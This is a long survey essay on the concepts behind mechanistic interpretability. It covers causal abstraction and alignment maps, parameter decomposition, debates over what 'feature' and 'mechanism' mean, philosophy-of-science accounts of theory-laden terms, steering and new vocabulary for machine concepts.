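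$$B_1 = \text{same}(A_1, A_2), \qquad B_2 = \text{same}(A_3, A_4), \qquad C = \text{same}(B_1, B_2)$$

For two diamonds and two smiling faces, $B_1$ and $B_2$ are both 1, so the answer $C$ is 1. For a diamond, a square and two smiling faces, $B_1$ is 0 and $B_2$ is 1, so $C$ is 0.

The function for $C$ is a mechanism in this sense even if nobody knows which parts carry it out. By the same standard, every large network has millions of mechanisms that are already known, because each neuron computes a known function of earlier ones. Researchers hope to discover a much smaller causal model, like these three equations, that also describes the network correctly.

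### Source code that nobody wrote

In 2021 a team at Anthropic compared its work on transformers to how a programmer might "reverse engineer complicated binaries into human-readable source code". A compiler turns the source code people write into a binary, the file of instructions a computer runs. In *Mechanistic?* (2024), Saphra and Wiegreffe call this comparison the first explicit definition of mechanistic interpretability, and later definitions have kept it.

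Comparing a neural network to a compiled binary is apt in one respect. Compiling usually removes variable names, so someone who has only the binary must work out what each variable is for, as interpretability researchers do with neurons. But the comparison misleadingly suggests that there is an original program to recover. Many different source files can compile to the same binary, and one of them is the real source only because somebody wrote it. Nobody wrote a network's weights as a program, so if two researchers reconstruct different programs from the same network, they have no original to check them against.

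Even if there was no original program, the comparison still assumes that some program is much shorter than the weights, does what the network does in roughly the same steps, and makes sense to a person. A network that had memorized a list of random phone numbers would be a counterexample, because no program much shorter than the list could reproduce the numbers.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi worry more about "alien concepts", which a network relies on but nobody could translate into human terms. They hope these are rare or unimportant, and state this as a conjecture called the Principle of Explanatory Optimism. They don't argue that it is true, but they say researchers should consider changing course if someone disproved its weaker form, which covers most, but not all, important behavior.

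### Four uses of "mechanistic"

The meaning of "mechanistic" has drifted further than that of "mechanism." Saphra and Wiegreffe found four uses of the adjective in interpretability research, two technical and two cultural. Many papers count as mechanistic in some of these senses but not others, such as a 2018 study in which language researchers trained probes for parts of speech.

| Use | What counts as mechanistic | Does the 2018 study count? |
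|---|---|---|
| Narrow technical | Work that finds causal mechanisms inside a network | No |
| Broad technical | Any work that describes a network's internals | Yes |
| Narrow cultural | Any work from the mechanistic interpretability community | No |
| Broad cultural | Any interpretability research, especially on language models | Yes |

Some researchers want to use "mechanistic" even more narrowly, only for explanations that trace a complete causal path from input to output. Most early work would not qualify. The discovery of induction heads, for example, didn't explain how a model recognizes that a text is repeating or how it uses these heads' output to make a prediction.

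Chris Olah introduced the term "mechanistic interpretability" in 2020, when most interpretability research concerned image classifiers. The dominant method highlighted the pixels that most influenced a classification, and many researchers had begun to doubt it. Olah has said he chose the name to distinguish the study of circuits from this method, so the term originally referred to a research approach.

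From 2021, the researchers who used the name "mechanistic interpretability" moved to language models. Others had been probing these networks and intervening on their neurons for years, and a workshop on the subject, BlackboxNLP, had been running since 2018. Many newcomers came from outside the field, often because they thought advanced AI might threaten human survival, and until mid-2023 they mostly published on forums such as LessWrong. The two groups used similar methods, so the name came to indicate who had done the work. In a popular 2022 guide, Neel Nanda distinguished the field by its culture and research taste. He counted activation patching as mechanistic, but not the paper he credited with the method, which used patching to edit a model's facts.

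Language researchers complained that the newcomers were reinventing their methods. Many of these language researchers then adopted the label "mechanistic" too, partly because students and funders were looking for it. By 2024 researchers were calling gradient-based attribution mechanistic, though the term had originally excluded such methods. Saphra and Wiegreffe belong to the older community and tell the story from its side, but they credit the newer one with making the field popular.

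Usage hasn't settled since. Three papers from 2025 draw the boundary in different places. *Unboxing the Black Box* (Kowalska and Kwaśnicka, 2025) proposes defining mechanistic interpretability as translating a network's inner computations into algorithms people can understand, and it includes methods that only observe the network. Ayonrinde and Jaburi require explanations to be causal and falsifiable, among other things. Williams and colleagues also apply the label to earlier research on language and vision. Because these definitions differ, a reader can't tell from the word "mechanistic" whether anyone intervened on the network. In October 2026, *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* still put "mechanisms" in quotation marks when describing what its method looks for.

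### Testing an algorithm against a network

Causal abstraction makes the narrow technical use precise by formally testing whether a small causal model describes a network. A researcher matches each variable in the causal model with some part of the network, makes corresponding changes to both, and checks whether their outputs still agree.

Geiger and colleagues illustrate it with a small hand-built network that solves the puzzle about pairs when each input is 0 or 1. The four neurons in its first layer compute

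$$\text{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2), \quad \text{ReLU}(x_2 - x_1), \quad \text{ReLU}(x_3 - x_4), \quad \text{ReLU}(x_4 - x_3)$$

The first two are both 0 if $x_1$ and $x_2$ are the same, and otherwise one of them is 1. Together they correspond to $B_1$, and the other two correspond to $B_2$. Later layers compute whether the pairs are alike.

On the input (1, 1, 0, 1), the first pair matches and the second doesn't, so the pairs aren't alike. A researcher runs the network on (1, 1, 0, 0), stores the values of the third and fourth neurons, and inserts them while the network processes (1, 1, 0, 1). The same swap in the algorithm changes $B_2$ from 0 to 1, so the pairs should count as alike, and the network's output changes to match. If the outputs match after such swaps for both variables and all inputs, the algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network. This is ordinary patching, except that the algorithm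 predicts the result of each patch. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of swaps for which that prediction is right.

Variables rarely match sets of neurons this neatly in trained networks. In a network trained on the puzzle, an earlier study found no sets of neurons that matched $B_1$ and $B_2$, but found a match after rotating the activations. Its method, distributed alignment search, trains the rotation to make the swaps succeed. Researchers call any reversible function from activations to new coordinates, such as this rotation, an alignment map. They apply the map, swap some of the new coordinates, and then undo the map.

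*When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out that two models can agree under corresponding interventions without anyone knowing which part of the lower-level model represents which variable. Knowing this requires each variable to have its own separate block of the network, and the philosophers' account also requires this localization.

### Almost any algorithm fits

A perfect match can also be uninformative. As Sun and Toneva remark, every circuit is a faithful interpretation of itself, but that interpretation doesn't help anyone understand the circuit. Even a match with a simple algorithm may not be much more informative if there is no limit on how complicated the alignment map can be.

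Geiger and colleagues show how this can happen with another circuit for the same puzzle. A part called $D_1$ compares the first pair, but nothing reads it. Another part, $D_2$, computes the whole answer from the four inputs in one step, and the output copies $D_2$. No part of this circuit compares only the second pair, so it seems wrong to say that it follows the three-equation algorithm. But an alignment map can supply what is missing:

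$$B_1 = D_1, \qquad B_2 = \text{same}(D_1, D_2)$$

Suppose the first pair matches and the second doesn't. Then $D_1$ is 1 and $D_2$ is 0, and the map correctly gives $B_2$ = 0. Now a researcher swaps in $B_2$ = 1 from another input and inverts the map, which sets $D_2$ to same(1, 1) = 1. The output becomes 1, as the algorithm predicts, and every other swap also gives the predicted output. But the circuit only copied $D_2$ to the output, and the comparison between $B_1$ and $B_2$ happened in the map.

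Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that this is nearly always possible. If the map can be any reversible function, then any algorithm for a task is a causal abstraction of any network that solves the task, given a few further assumptions. The most important is that no two inputs produce the same activation at any layer. The map can then in effect look up which input the network received and work out the algorithm's variables for it. After a swap, it can pick an activation that leads to the required output. (The proof also assumes that the possible inputs are countable, that every layer has some activation leading to each output, and that the algorithm's steps fit into the network in order.)

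The experiments went beyond the theorem, because some of the networks couldn't do the task. They used Pythia models with 31 million to 410 million weights, a version of the indirect object task, and a multilayer neural network as the alignment map. The two smallest models never learned the task, yet models of every size reached perfect accuracy on the swaps when their weights were still random. The largest model began to learn the task after about 3,000 training steps, but an eight-layer map scored almost perfectly from the start of training. These scores evidently reflect what the map can compute rather than what the model does.

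Some algorithms were hard to fit. On the puzzle about pairs, an algorithm that only passes along the first object stayed at about 50% with every kind of map, apparently because the map was too small. So the theorem guarantees that a suitable map exists, but not that training will find it.

The philosophers Hilary Putnam and John Searle had raised this problem earlier, when they objected to the idea that the brain runs programs. They argued that, if the mapping can be chosen freely enough, a rock or a wall runs programs too.

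### What restores the content

Sutter and colleagues conclude that causal abstraction is uninformative without an assumption about how networks store information. The usual assumption is that they store it linearly, which restricts the map to rotations or other linear functions. No linear map could recover $B_2$ from $D_1$ and $D_2$, because $B_2$ depends on whether the two are equal. A linear probe failed to turn "mine or yours" into "black or white" in Othello-GPT for the same reason. In the largest Pythia model, the score with a linear map rose roughly in step with the model's ability, as it should in a good test.

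A test that assumes representations are linear can't count as evidence that they are, and may miss mechanisms that use nonlinear ones.

Linear maps don't exclude every false match either. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) imagine adding a neuron to a language model that records the gender of a sentence's subject and has no outgoing weights, much like the unit $u$. The model also has a direction that controls whether the next verb is singular or plural. If the gender neuron is −3 for "man" and 3 for "woman", and the value along the number direction is −1 for singular and 1 for plural, then "The man next to the counter" gives (−3, −1) and "The woman next to the counter" gives (3, −1).

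Rotating by 45 degrees gives a coordinate along the diagonal (1, 1). Swapping that coordinate from the "woman" sentence into the "man" sentence adds 3 to both entries and gives (0, 2). The number reading is now positive, so the model continues with "are". The map has carried information from an unused neuron into a direction that the model does use, which makes it look as though the model uses the subject's gender to choose a plural verb. *Parasite Features* reports that distributed alignment search with linear maps found false matches of this kind in two real tasks, grammatical agreement and two-digit addition.

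Geiger and colleagues respond differently to the triviality result. They accept that a network implements any algorithm that passes the test under some map, because the map lets a researcher control the network exactly as the algorithm prescribes. But they deny that every such algorithm explains the network. A good explanation should predict what the network will do on inputs nobody has tried, or after further training. If a child solves the puzzle by comparing two comparisons, the child should also be able to solve it with arrows that point up or down.

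Some evidence suggests that this requirement is useful. A complex alignment map had low accuracy when Sutter and colleagues tested it on names that weren't in its training data. Geiger and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which variables located with linear maps helped predict how well a model would do on unfamiliar versions of a task, such as a question about prices in a different currency.

Testing on new inputs has the advantage of not assuming how the network stores anything. But it wouldn't show that the gender neuron is unused, because the neuron would be right about new nouns too. To find that out, researchers have to check whether the intact network relies on the proposed path. Removing the gender neuron would not change the model's output on any ordinary sentence, so the neuron can't be part of how the model chooses verbs. Few directions in real models are completely inert, so the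 answer will usually be less clear.

### Mechanisms in the weights

Since 2025, some researchers have looked for mechanisms in a network's weights rather than its activations. *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025) argues that the weights are a natural place to look because training creates mechanisms by changing them, and that methods based on activations haven't produced a standard way to divide a model (for example, one feature can split into several).

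All of a network's weights together form one long list, $\theta$. Parameter decomposition writes this list as a sum of others of the same length, called parameter components:

$$\theta = P_1 + P_2 + \dots + P_n$$

*Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) requires the components it splits a network into to add up to the original weights, and the network to need as few of them as possible on each input. It also prefers simple components. A set that meets these requirements counts as the network's mechanisms. The first requirement is called faithfulness, a term that for circuits concerns the network's behavior rather than its weights.

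A single layer with four weights shows how this works. Here are two ways to split it:

$$\begin{pmatrix} 2 & 1 \\ 1 & 2 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 0 \\ 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 \\ 0 & 2 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 1.5 & 1.5 \\ 1.5 & 1.5 \end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix} 0.5 & -0.5 \\ -0.5 & 0.5 \end{pmatrix}$$

All four components are equally simple, since each responds to one input direction and writes to one output direction. If every input is (1, 0) or (0, 1), the left-hand split is better because only one of its components is active on each input, while the right-hand split needs both. The reverse is true if every input is (1, 1) or (1, −1).

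The weights are the same in both cases, so what counts as their mechanisms depends on the inputs. If all four inputs are equally common, both splits need 1.5 components on average, so this requirement gives no reason to prefer either.

Parameter components are more like the parts of a machine than activations are, because they stay in place from one input to the next. But the definition leaves out much of what the philosophers' account requires, namely a phenomenon that the components produce and how they work together to produce it. Researchers have to establish both afterwards.

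*Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025), which introduced an early version of the method, states that this version can recover a network's mechanisms only if the network has a unique set of them, in some meaningful sense, and they combine by addition in the weights. It reports that the second condition approximately held in the networks it studied. It also notes that lists of numbers can add up to the right weights and still be unrelated to the mechanisms. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* accordingly calls components with the right properties good candidates for mechanisms. This is better than defining them as mechanisms, because a candidate can turn out not to be one.

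### One decomposition or several

Researchers also disagree about whether a network has a unique set of mechanisms. Ayonrinde and Jaburi take the realist side and require a mechanistic explanation to be "ontic", meaning that it refers to real entities. The claim that the aether pushed a pen off a desk describes a cause and an effect, but it fails as an explanation because there is no aether. Likewise, an explanation of a network shouldn't refer to features that the network doesn't have.

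They call the target of such explanations the ur-explanation, an idealized account of the model's behavior in terms of the structures it has learned, and they hold that it is unique. They call an explanation faithful if it matches the model's output and its intermediate steps match the model's activations at each layer.

Nobody can check an explanation directly against the ur-explanation, so Ayonrinde and Jaburi borrow an argument from the philosophy of science that the success of scientific theories would be a miracle if they weren't at least roughly true. They argue that if an explanation accurately predicts a network's activations layer after layer, it is probably close to the ur-explanation.

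This argument needs care because alignment maps can score perfectly even on random networks. A map fitted to the data can succeed without describing anything true about the network, and such success is no miracle. But the argument concerns novel predictions, and the one map tested on new names failed. A realist can therefore reasonably discount success on the examples used to fit the map.

The argument gives much less support to uniqueness. Both ways of splitting the four weights describe the layer exactly and predict its output on every input. If the ur-explanation is the full computation, weight by weight, it is unique, but it is also the trivial interpretation that Sun and Toneva mention. If it is shorter, someone has to show that only one shorter account is correct. Ayonrinde and Jaburi could reply that they define the ur-explanation for a particular range of inputs. That settles which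 split is correct when the inputs are only (1, 0) and (0, 1), but not when all four inputs are equally common.

Williams and colleagues take the opposing view, explanatory pluralism, which holds that understanding a system often requires several models that cut across one another. They expect different decompositions to suit different purposes.

Their case for pluralism rests partly on the levels of mechanisms in biology, which give it less support than it needs. An account of ion channels fits inside an account of neurons firing, so a realist can accept both as descriptions of one mechanism at two scales. The two splits of the four weights are a better example for pluralism because they are at the same scale and neither is part of the other.

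Pluralism also has to exclude some decompositions. The map for $D_1$ and $D_2$ gives perfect control over the circuit, and control is one of the aims that Williams and colleagues list. But anyone who believed that the circuit compares two comparisons would expect it to fail without $D_1$, the only part devoted to the first pair, and deleting $D_1$ changes nothing. A defender can redescribe the deletion as a simultaneous change to $B_1$ and $B_2$ with effects that cancel out, but only after seeing the result. Williams and colleagues can reject this decomposition because they also ask for prediction and causal understanding. With those requirements, however, usefulness is no longer the only standard, and the facts about the circuit limit which decompositions are acceptable.

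The two sides disagree less than their slogans suggest. Ayonrinde and Jaburi agree that the best explanation depends on what a person wants to do with it and how precise it has to be. The two sides still disagree about whether all good explanations are partial views of a single underlying one. A realist could support the claim that they are by showing that methods with different assumptions divide a network in the same places. The evidence for curve detectors is roughly of this kind, because several types of test supported the same account. But in GPT-2, the circuit researchers found for a task depended heavily on how they tested it.

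## What philosophy of science says about theory-laden terms

Philosophers call a term or an observation theory-laden if its meaning or content depends on accepting some theory. Scientists have often named things before they understood them. In the 1770s, many chemists wrote confidently about phlogiston, a substance they believed burning things released. Physicists still use the word "mass", although Einstein changed what they believe about it. Philosophers have argued since the 1950s about how much harm theory-ladenness does. Most of them had physics and chemistry in mind, so applying their ideas to neural networks takes some extrapolation.

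### What scientists see, record and mean

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Theory and Observation in Science* (2009) separates three claims that people often conflate: that theory shapes what scientists see, what they think is worth recording, and what the words in their reports mean. Each claim matters to interpretability in a different way.

The phrase "theory-laden" and the claim that seeing depends on theory both come from Hanson's *Patterns of Discovery* (1958). Hanson imagined the astronomers Johannes Kepler and Tycho Brahe watching the dawn together. The light affects their eyes in the same way, and they could draw identical sketches. But Tycho, who thinks the sun circles the earth, sees the sun begin its daily circuit, while Kepler sees the horizon drop away from a stationary sun. Hanson denied that they first see the same thing and then interpret it differently. He argued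 that seeing an X-ray tube includes seeing that it would smash if it fell on stone.

Norton (2025), in *The Terminal Obsession*, finds nothing mysterious in this, because "see" can refer to what happens in people's eyes or to what they recognize. Two people can look at the same house and only one recognize it as a childhood home.

That reply seems fair for the dawn, but Hanson also had a harder example. Two biologists look at a stained cell under a microscope. One sees a clot produced by bad staining, while the other sees an organ, the Golgi body, and asks why staining should create artifacts here when it reveals genuine organs elsewhere. Neither can prove their view from the slide alone, though electron microscopes later showed that the organ exists. Researchers who use sparse autoencoders are in a similar position. Someone who expects a network to contain separate features may see a latent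 as part of the network, while a skeptic sees it as a product of the autoencoder's training.

A good control can help. In the 1920s, Hans Pettersson's assistants watched a screen for faint flashes from particles, and reported them for silicon and other elements where Ernest Rutherford's group saw none. Rutherford's colleague James Chadwick visited the laboratory and secretly alternated normal runs with runs in which no particles could reach the screen. The assistants reported flashes at nearly the same rate in both. The random networks that Heap and colleagues tested were a similar control for latents, though the results discredited the scores for descriptions of latents more than the latents themselves.

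Philosophers also dispute how far theory influences perception. Fodor's *Observation Reconsidered* (1984) defended the possibility of theory-neutral observation. A standard example is the Müller-Lyer illusion, in which two equal lines look unequal because of the arrowheads at their ends. People who have measured the lines still see one as longer, so what they know doesn't change what they see. Churchland (1988) replied that Fodor's view of perception was almost certainly false, and that even if it were true, it wouldn't give science a theory-neutral foundation, because observation would still depend on assumptions built into everyone's visual system.

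This dispute matters less in interpretability than in astronomy, because interpretability researchers seldom rely on delicate visual judgments. They can agree about which words activated a latent even when they disagree about what it means.

Thomas Kuhn made all three claims in *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962), but his pendulum example concerns what people choose to record. An Aristotelian physicist would see a stone swinging on a string as falling with difficulty, and would measure its weight, its starting height and the time it took to come to rest. Galileo saw it as moving along part of a circle, so he measured the length of the string, the angle and the time per swing.

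Of the three claims, this one best fits the labels that researchers write from a latent's top-activating examples, the texts on which it is most active. The choice of those texts already depends on the theoretical assumptions that a latent's meaning is clearest where its value is highest, and that what activates it matters more than what it does to later layers. Smith's latents for singular and plural nouns seemed to have narrower meanings because of this choice. A researcher who believed that meaning depends on use would have started with different data, such as the effects of ablating the latent.

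This kind of influence is fairly easy to correct once someone notices it, because the weaker activations are available on the same computer. The researchers who studied the French neuron, for example, recorded its value on every token.

### What the words in a report mean

Labeling a latent "French" adds a claim about its meaning. Joshi and colleagues point out that an accurate description predicts when a latent is active on new text, which is a correlation. That correlation doesn't confirm that the latent corresponds to the concept in the description or has the causal role the name suggests.

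In *Explanation, Reduction, and Empiricism* (1962), Feyerabend argued that a new general theory changes what even the plainest observation words mean. This is clearest with instruments, whose readings "do not mean anything unless we possess a theory". Someone who knew only how a voltmeter's needle moves and what happens inside the instrument couldn't infer that it indicates voltage. People first thought that Galileo's thermoscope, an early thermometer, measured a property of the heated body, but they later learned that its reading also depended on the air pressure and the shape of the enclosure.

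The word "representation" has a similar history. After probes performed well on networks with random weights, researchers could no longer treat a probe's accuracy simply as a measure of what the network represented, even though the accuracies reported in earlier papers had not changed.

Feyerabend went further in a 1965 essay, arguing that if each theory gives its own meanings to the words in observation reports, two rival theories may not share a single observation statement. In that case, no experiment can decide between them.

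Norton replies that scientists can "wind back" to a description that doesn't use the disputed terms. Joseph Priestley, who believed in phlogiston, taught Antoine Lavoisier to test a gas by mixing it with another over water and noting how far the water level changed. Priestley thought the change showed how much phlogiston the gas contained. Lavoisier came to think it indicated oxygen, but he kept reporting the same water levels. McDermott's renaming test is a way to wind back too. Replacing "the French feature" with G0034 leaves a record of activations and losses that people can accept whether or not they believe in features.

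Describing a result in less theoretical terms won't make the test fair if the method guarantees the result. Kosso (1998), in *Observation*, suggests that theory-laden observations can still provide a real test when the theory behind them is independent of the one being tested. Even a test that assumes the theory it is testing can be fair. Robert Millikan assumed that electric charge comes in equal units when he designed his oil-drop experiment, but his results could have shown that it doesn't.

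Sparse autoencoders always describe activations as sums of directions, so finding directions with them is no evidence that networks use directions. But the method's assumptions did not stop Engels and colleagues from using the autoencoders' latents to find a circle representing the days of the week, which counts against the claim that every feature is a single direction.

### Activations as data

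Another reply to the worry about theory-laden observation is that theories seldom have to explain observations directly. Bogen and Woodward (1988), in *Saving the Phenomena*, distinguish data from phenomena, which are the regular events and processes that scientists infer from data. A theory can explain why lead melts at about 327.5 °C, but no theory predicts every thermometer reading, because too many accidental factors affect the readings. When Bernard Katz recorded electrical activity in nerves, his equipment also picked up the heavy footsteps of his teacher, A. V. Hill, on the stairs outside, and a theory of nerves doesn't have to explain that part of the data.

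For the French neuron, the data are its activations on particular tokens. The phenomenon is that these activations are high in French text and low in most other text. "The model represents French" is a theoretical claim that might explain it. Keeping the three apart makes it easier to say what someone disagrees with, because a critic can accept the data and the phenomenon but reject the claim about representation.

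The comparison fails in one respect, measurement error. Ayonrinde and Jaburi observe that measurements of a neural network are exact and perfectly reproducible, unlike those in other sciences. If the French neuron responds to a French name in an English sentence, it will respond every time, and that response comes from the same weights as all its others. The response isn't noise, so a researcher who sets it aside is deciding what the phenomenon is.

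Decisions to leave out data need a reason. In 1912 Millikan wrote "Publish" next to the data for one oil drop, then worked out that it gave an unusual value for the charge and wrote "Won't work". He never published the result or explained why he had left it out.

Researchers face a problem like Hill's footsteps when they train a sparse autoencoder, because training starts from random weights. A latent that appears in only one run may reflect that run more than the network being studied.

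### Did "feature" keep its subject?

Interpretability researchers first used "feature" mostly for neurons and later for directions. They may have learned more about the same things, as chemists did about gold. Or they may have started using the word for different things, in which case some results from 2020 have no bearing on claims made since. Which of these happened depends on how a theoretical term gets its meaning. Philosophers have given at least four accounts of this, but they weren't writing about "feature", so applying their accounts to it requires inference.

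#### The measuring procedure

The physicist Percy Bridgman held in 1927 that a concept is "nothing more than a set of operations". Length measured with a rod and length measured with light are then two concepts, even if the measurements always agree. By this standard, the word "feature" has changed its meaning in interpretability research. In 2020, researchers identified a feature by generating images that excited a neuron and tracing the neuron's weights. Later they identified one by training a probe or a sparse autoencoder.

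Bridgman's operationalism is a sensible policy for some words, such as "faithfulness". A circuit's faithfulness score depends on how researchers ablate the rest of the network.

Operationalism has a well-known problem as a theory of meaning: if every new procedure makes a new concept, nobody can find a better way to measure the same thing. Joshi and colleagues argue that what researchers can discover about a model depends on how they can interact with it. Their example is two iron filings, one magnetized and one not, which look and weigh the same but respond differently to a magnet. The filings differed before anyone had a magnet, so it is natural to say that the magnet revealed the difference.

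The case for curve detectors also depended on several procedures, which were convincing together because they seemed to give evidence about the same thing. Bridgman would have to describe the agreement among their results as a correlation among several different things.

#### The role in a theory

David Lewis proposed in 1970 that a theory defines its own new terms by the roles it gives them. Take everything the theory claims about features, replace the word "feature" with a variable $x$, and call the result $T(x)$. Then

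$$\text{feature} = \text{the } x \text{ such that } T(x)$$

Lewis later compared this to a detective who describes how an unknown person committed a murder. "The murderer" refers to whoever did what the detective describes, or to no one if nobody did.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi come close to this view. They describe features as the relevant variables in a model's computation, which researchers have to posit and discover "like subatomic particles", and they don't commit to any account of how a network stores features.

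Whether the field changed the subject then depends on what $T$ includes. If $T$ claims only that features stand for properties of the input and that later layers use them, the subject stayed the same. Researchers first thought that neurons filled this role and later that directions filled it better. A stronger $T$ would also claim that each feature has one meaning that people can understand, and that a list of all the features describes the whole computation. If Smith's objections are right, nothing fills this stronger role, so "feature," like "phlogiston," would have referred to nothing both before and after the change.

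Lewis also required that only one thing fill the role. Two sparse autoencoders with different latents might fit $T$ equally well, and by his 1970 standard the term would then refer to nothing. He allowed a term to refer to something that nearly fits its role, which helps if $T$ contains a few mistakes but not when several things fit equally well.

#### The samples

Hilary Putnam thought that samples matter more than descriptions in determining what a word refers to. In 1750, "water" referred to the substance in rivers and lakes, which was H₂O, although nobody knew it. People could therefore be wrong about almost everything about water and still be talking about it.

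Early examples of features included curve detectors and dog-head detectors. On Putnam's account, "feature" refers to whatever kind of thing these examples are. If that kind is *direction*, researchers in 2020 were already talking about directions, and most of their examples happened to line up with single neurons.

But the samples belong to several kinds at once. A curve detector is a neuron, a direction, a part of a circuit and something that people can understand. Chemists can pick out H₂O as the important kind because so much of what water does depends on it. Nobody has shown that any one of these kinds explains curve detectors in that way. "Feature" could also turn out to name more than one kind of thing, as "jade" names two different minerals. Prieto and colleagues' distinction between recording presence and recording a value suggests that it might.

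Norton offers a further reason why a word such as "mass" can survive a change of theory. Nature contains few things that the word could refer to, so even a description with errors still singles out one of them. This reason does not apply to "feature," because a layer has infinitely many directions and neighboring ones are almost the same. A small change in the description may therefore pick out a different direction.

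#### The occasion

Philip Kitcher argued in 1978 that a word can refer to different things on different occasions, depending on what led the speaker to use it. Priestley called oxygen "dephlogisticated air", meaning air without its phlogiston. When he stated his theory, the phrase referred to nothing, because phlogiston doesn't exist. But when he reported that he had breathed the gas and that his chest felt light and easy afterwards, the phrase referred to oxygen.

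Similarly, whether "feature" refers to anything seems to depend on how it is used. When Olah and colleagues wrote about features that respond to curves, they were referring to particular neurons in InceptionV1, and their findings about those neurons are still true. But when somebody writes about a network's "true" features, the phrase may refer to nothing.

This is probably the most accurate account of what happened, although it is inconvenient for readers, who have to work out what each writer was looking at. It also relies on hindsight, since historians can sort Priestley's sentences because they know about oxygen. Nobody yet knows what the equivalent of oxygen is for neural networks, or whether there is one.

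### If researchers can steer it, is it real?

Ian Hacking thought experiments could settle what exists even when theories about it were disputed. In *Representing and Intervening* (1983), he described physicists who changed the electric charge on a small niobium ball by spraying it with electrons or positrons. "If you can spray them then they are real", he wrote. A physicist could believe in electrons for this reason without believing any particular theory of what they are.

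Steering manipulates a model's activations, which everyone already agreed were real. When researchers add a vector for French, the text becomes more French, so steering seems to meet Hacking's criterion. But adding a random vector would also change the activations, and a large enough one would change the text. The criterion therefore has to apply to something more specific, such as a state that the network itself uses to represent French.

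Hacking's condition for believing that something exists is also stricter than his slogan suggests. Experimenting *on* something doesn't require believing that it exists, but we should be convinced that it does when scientists use it as a tool to investigate something else. The physicists with the niobium ball relied on what electrons do to a charge when they looked for free quarks.

Most steering experiments don't meet this condition, because researchers steer along a direction to learn about that same direction. In one exception, Gupta and colleagues used a separate time-of-day direction as an instrument. Because this direction affected the predicted hour, the lack of an effect around the weekday circle was informative.

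Electrons also behave the same way from one laboratory to the next. Joshi and colleagues are more cautious about steering. If changing an activation makes a model refuse requests, they think this shows only that the intervention changes refusals under the conditions tested, not that researchers have found *the* mechanism for refusal or that the intervention will work on new jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's refusals). Braun found that steering vectors pointing in different directions could produce the same behavior about equally well, which adds to the doubt.

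Successful manipulation can support the wrong name. In the example from *Parasite Features*, the coordinate that seemed to carry the subject's gender did control the verb, but only through the part of it that tracked grammatical number. Hacking's criterion supports the claim that something is there, but the researcher still has to find out what it is by other means.

### A defense of loose words

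Williams and colleagues note that people often describe mechanistic interpretability as "pre-paradigmatic", a term from Kuhn's work for a science without a settled framework. Historians have found that sciences at this stage can make good progress with words that nobody could define, so interpretability researchers may not need to define their terms properly before they do more experiments.

Friedrich Steinle has studied how Charles Dufay investigated electricity in the 1730s. Dufay rubbed and tested many materials without a developed theory of electricity. Electrified objects sometimes attracted and sometimes repelled each other, and he couldn't find a rule for this until he proposed that there were two electricities, one typical of glass and the other of amber and resins. Objects with the same kind repel each other, and objects with different kinds attract. If Dufay had begun by strictly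 defining electricity as a single thing, he would have had to abandon that definition to state his discovery.

Uljana Feest argues that psychologists can define a term by a test to get an investigation started, then revise the definition as they learn more. Implicit memory, for example, affects what people do without their consciously remembering anything. Psychologists defined it by tests such as whether people complete a word fragment more easily if they have recently seen the whole word. On Feest's account, they can use such a definition without accepting Bridgman's view that the test is all the term means.

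The term "feature" gives some support to this defense, because its looseness let researchers state the superposition hypothesis. If Olah and colleagues had defined a feature as a neuron, the claim that a layer can represent more features than it has neurons would have been a contradiction.

Dufay's case also suggests when a loose term is a problem. His results forced him to make the word more precise, and his rule could have failed on the next material he tested. Broadening "feature" to cover each counterexample, the habit Smith complained about, makes the word less precise and claims that use it harder to refute. The need for a definition also depends on how the word is used. An exploratory study can do without one, but a company that claims its model has no feature for deception needs to explain what it looked for.

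### New words for machine concepts

Better definitions won't be enough if human words don't fit what networks have learned. *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim, 2025) assumes that people and machines divide up the world differently. It proposes inventing new words, some for machine concepts that people need to learn and others for human concepts that people want to teach machines.

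In 2017 OpenAI reported a "sentiment neuron", whose activation predicted fairly well whether a text was positive or negative. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim prefer to call what it tracks "sentiment_M", with M for machine. The label is meant to remind readers that what the neuron tracks probably differs from human ideas of sentiment in systematic ways not yet understood. McDermott's G0034 had a similar purpose, but "sentiment_M" also gives a useful hint of what researchers have found so far, though readers may well come to ignore the M.

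A new word also has to be general enough to use often and specific enough to be informative. A word for the exact arrangement of chairs around one table would rarely be useful, while "thing" applies to nearly everything and tells the listener very little. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim think that describing a network weight by weight is too specific and that testing only its outputs is too general.

Their best evidence that machines have concepts people lack comes from games. In 2016, AlphaGo's 37th move in its second game against Lee Sedol surprised expert players, and the general idea behind it is still unclear. Lisa Schut and colleagues later extracted chess concepts from AlphaZero that were new to strong human players, and taught them to four top grandmasters. This is good evidence that a network can have concepts nobody has named, but the grandmasters learned them, so people can understand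 these concepts.

Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim accept that any concept may be describable in existing words, given a long enough description. They argue that new words are still needed because such descriptions would be too cumbersome to use, as it would be to discuss buildings without the word "house", and because short words combine easily into others such as "houseboat". This is a good argument for inventing words, but it doesn't fully support their title's claim that we can't understand AI using our existing vocabulary. If a paragraph of ordinary English can explain a machine concept, people can understand it with the words they already have, though more slowly.

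Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025), in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, tested a way to teach a model new words. They added one word to the vocabulary of Gemma 3 4B, a small Google model, and trained only that word's vector, using requests such as "Give me a ___ answer" followed by answers of the kind they wanted. For seven simple concepts, including flattery, wrong answers and single-sentence answers, using the new word closed an average of 92% of the gap between the model's usual behavior and the training examples.

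The researchers also asked the model what each word meant, then tested its explanations by putting them in place of the words. The explanations closed 83% of the gap on average, but only 32% for one word that had made the model use "like" about as often as in the training examples. So the model could act on a word without describing it well, even when any person could describe the concept.

One suggested synonym for the word for single-sentence answers was "lack". Asking Gemma for "a lack answer" cut its average answer from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. The same request cut the median answer of Gemini 2.5 Flash, another Google model, from 37 sentences to 4. "Lack" is called a machine-only synonym because it makes the models' answers shorter, although people don't use it to mean brevity.

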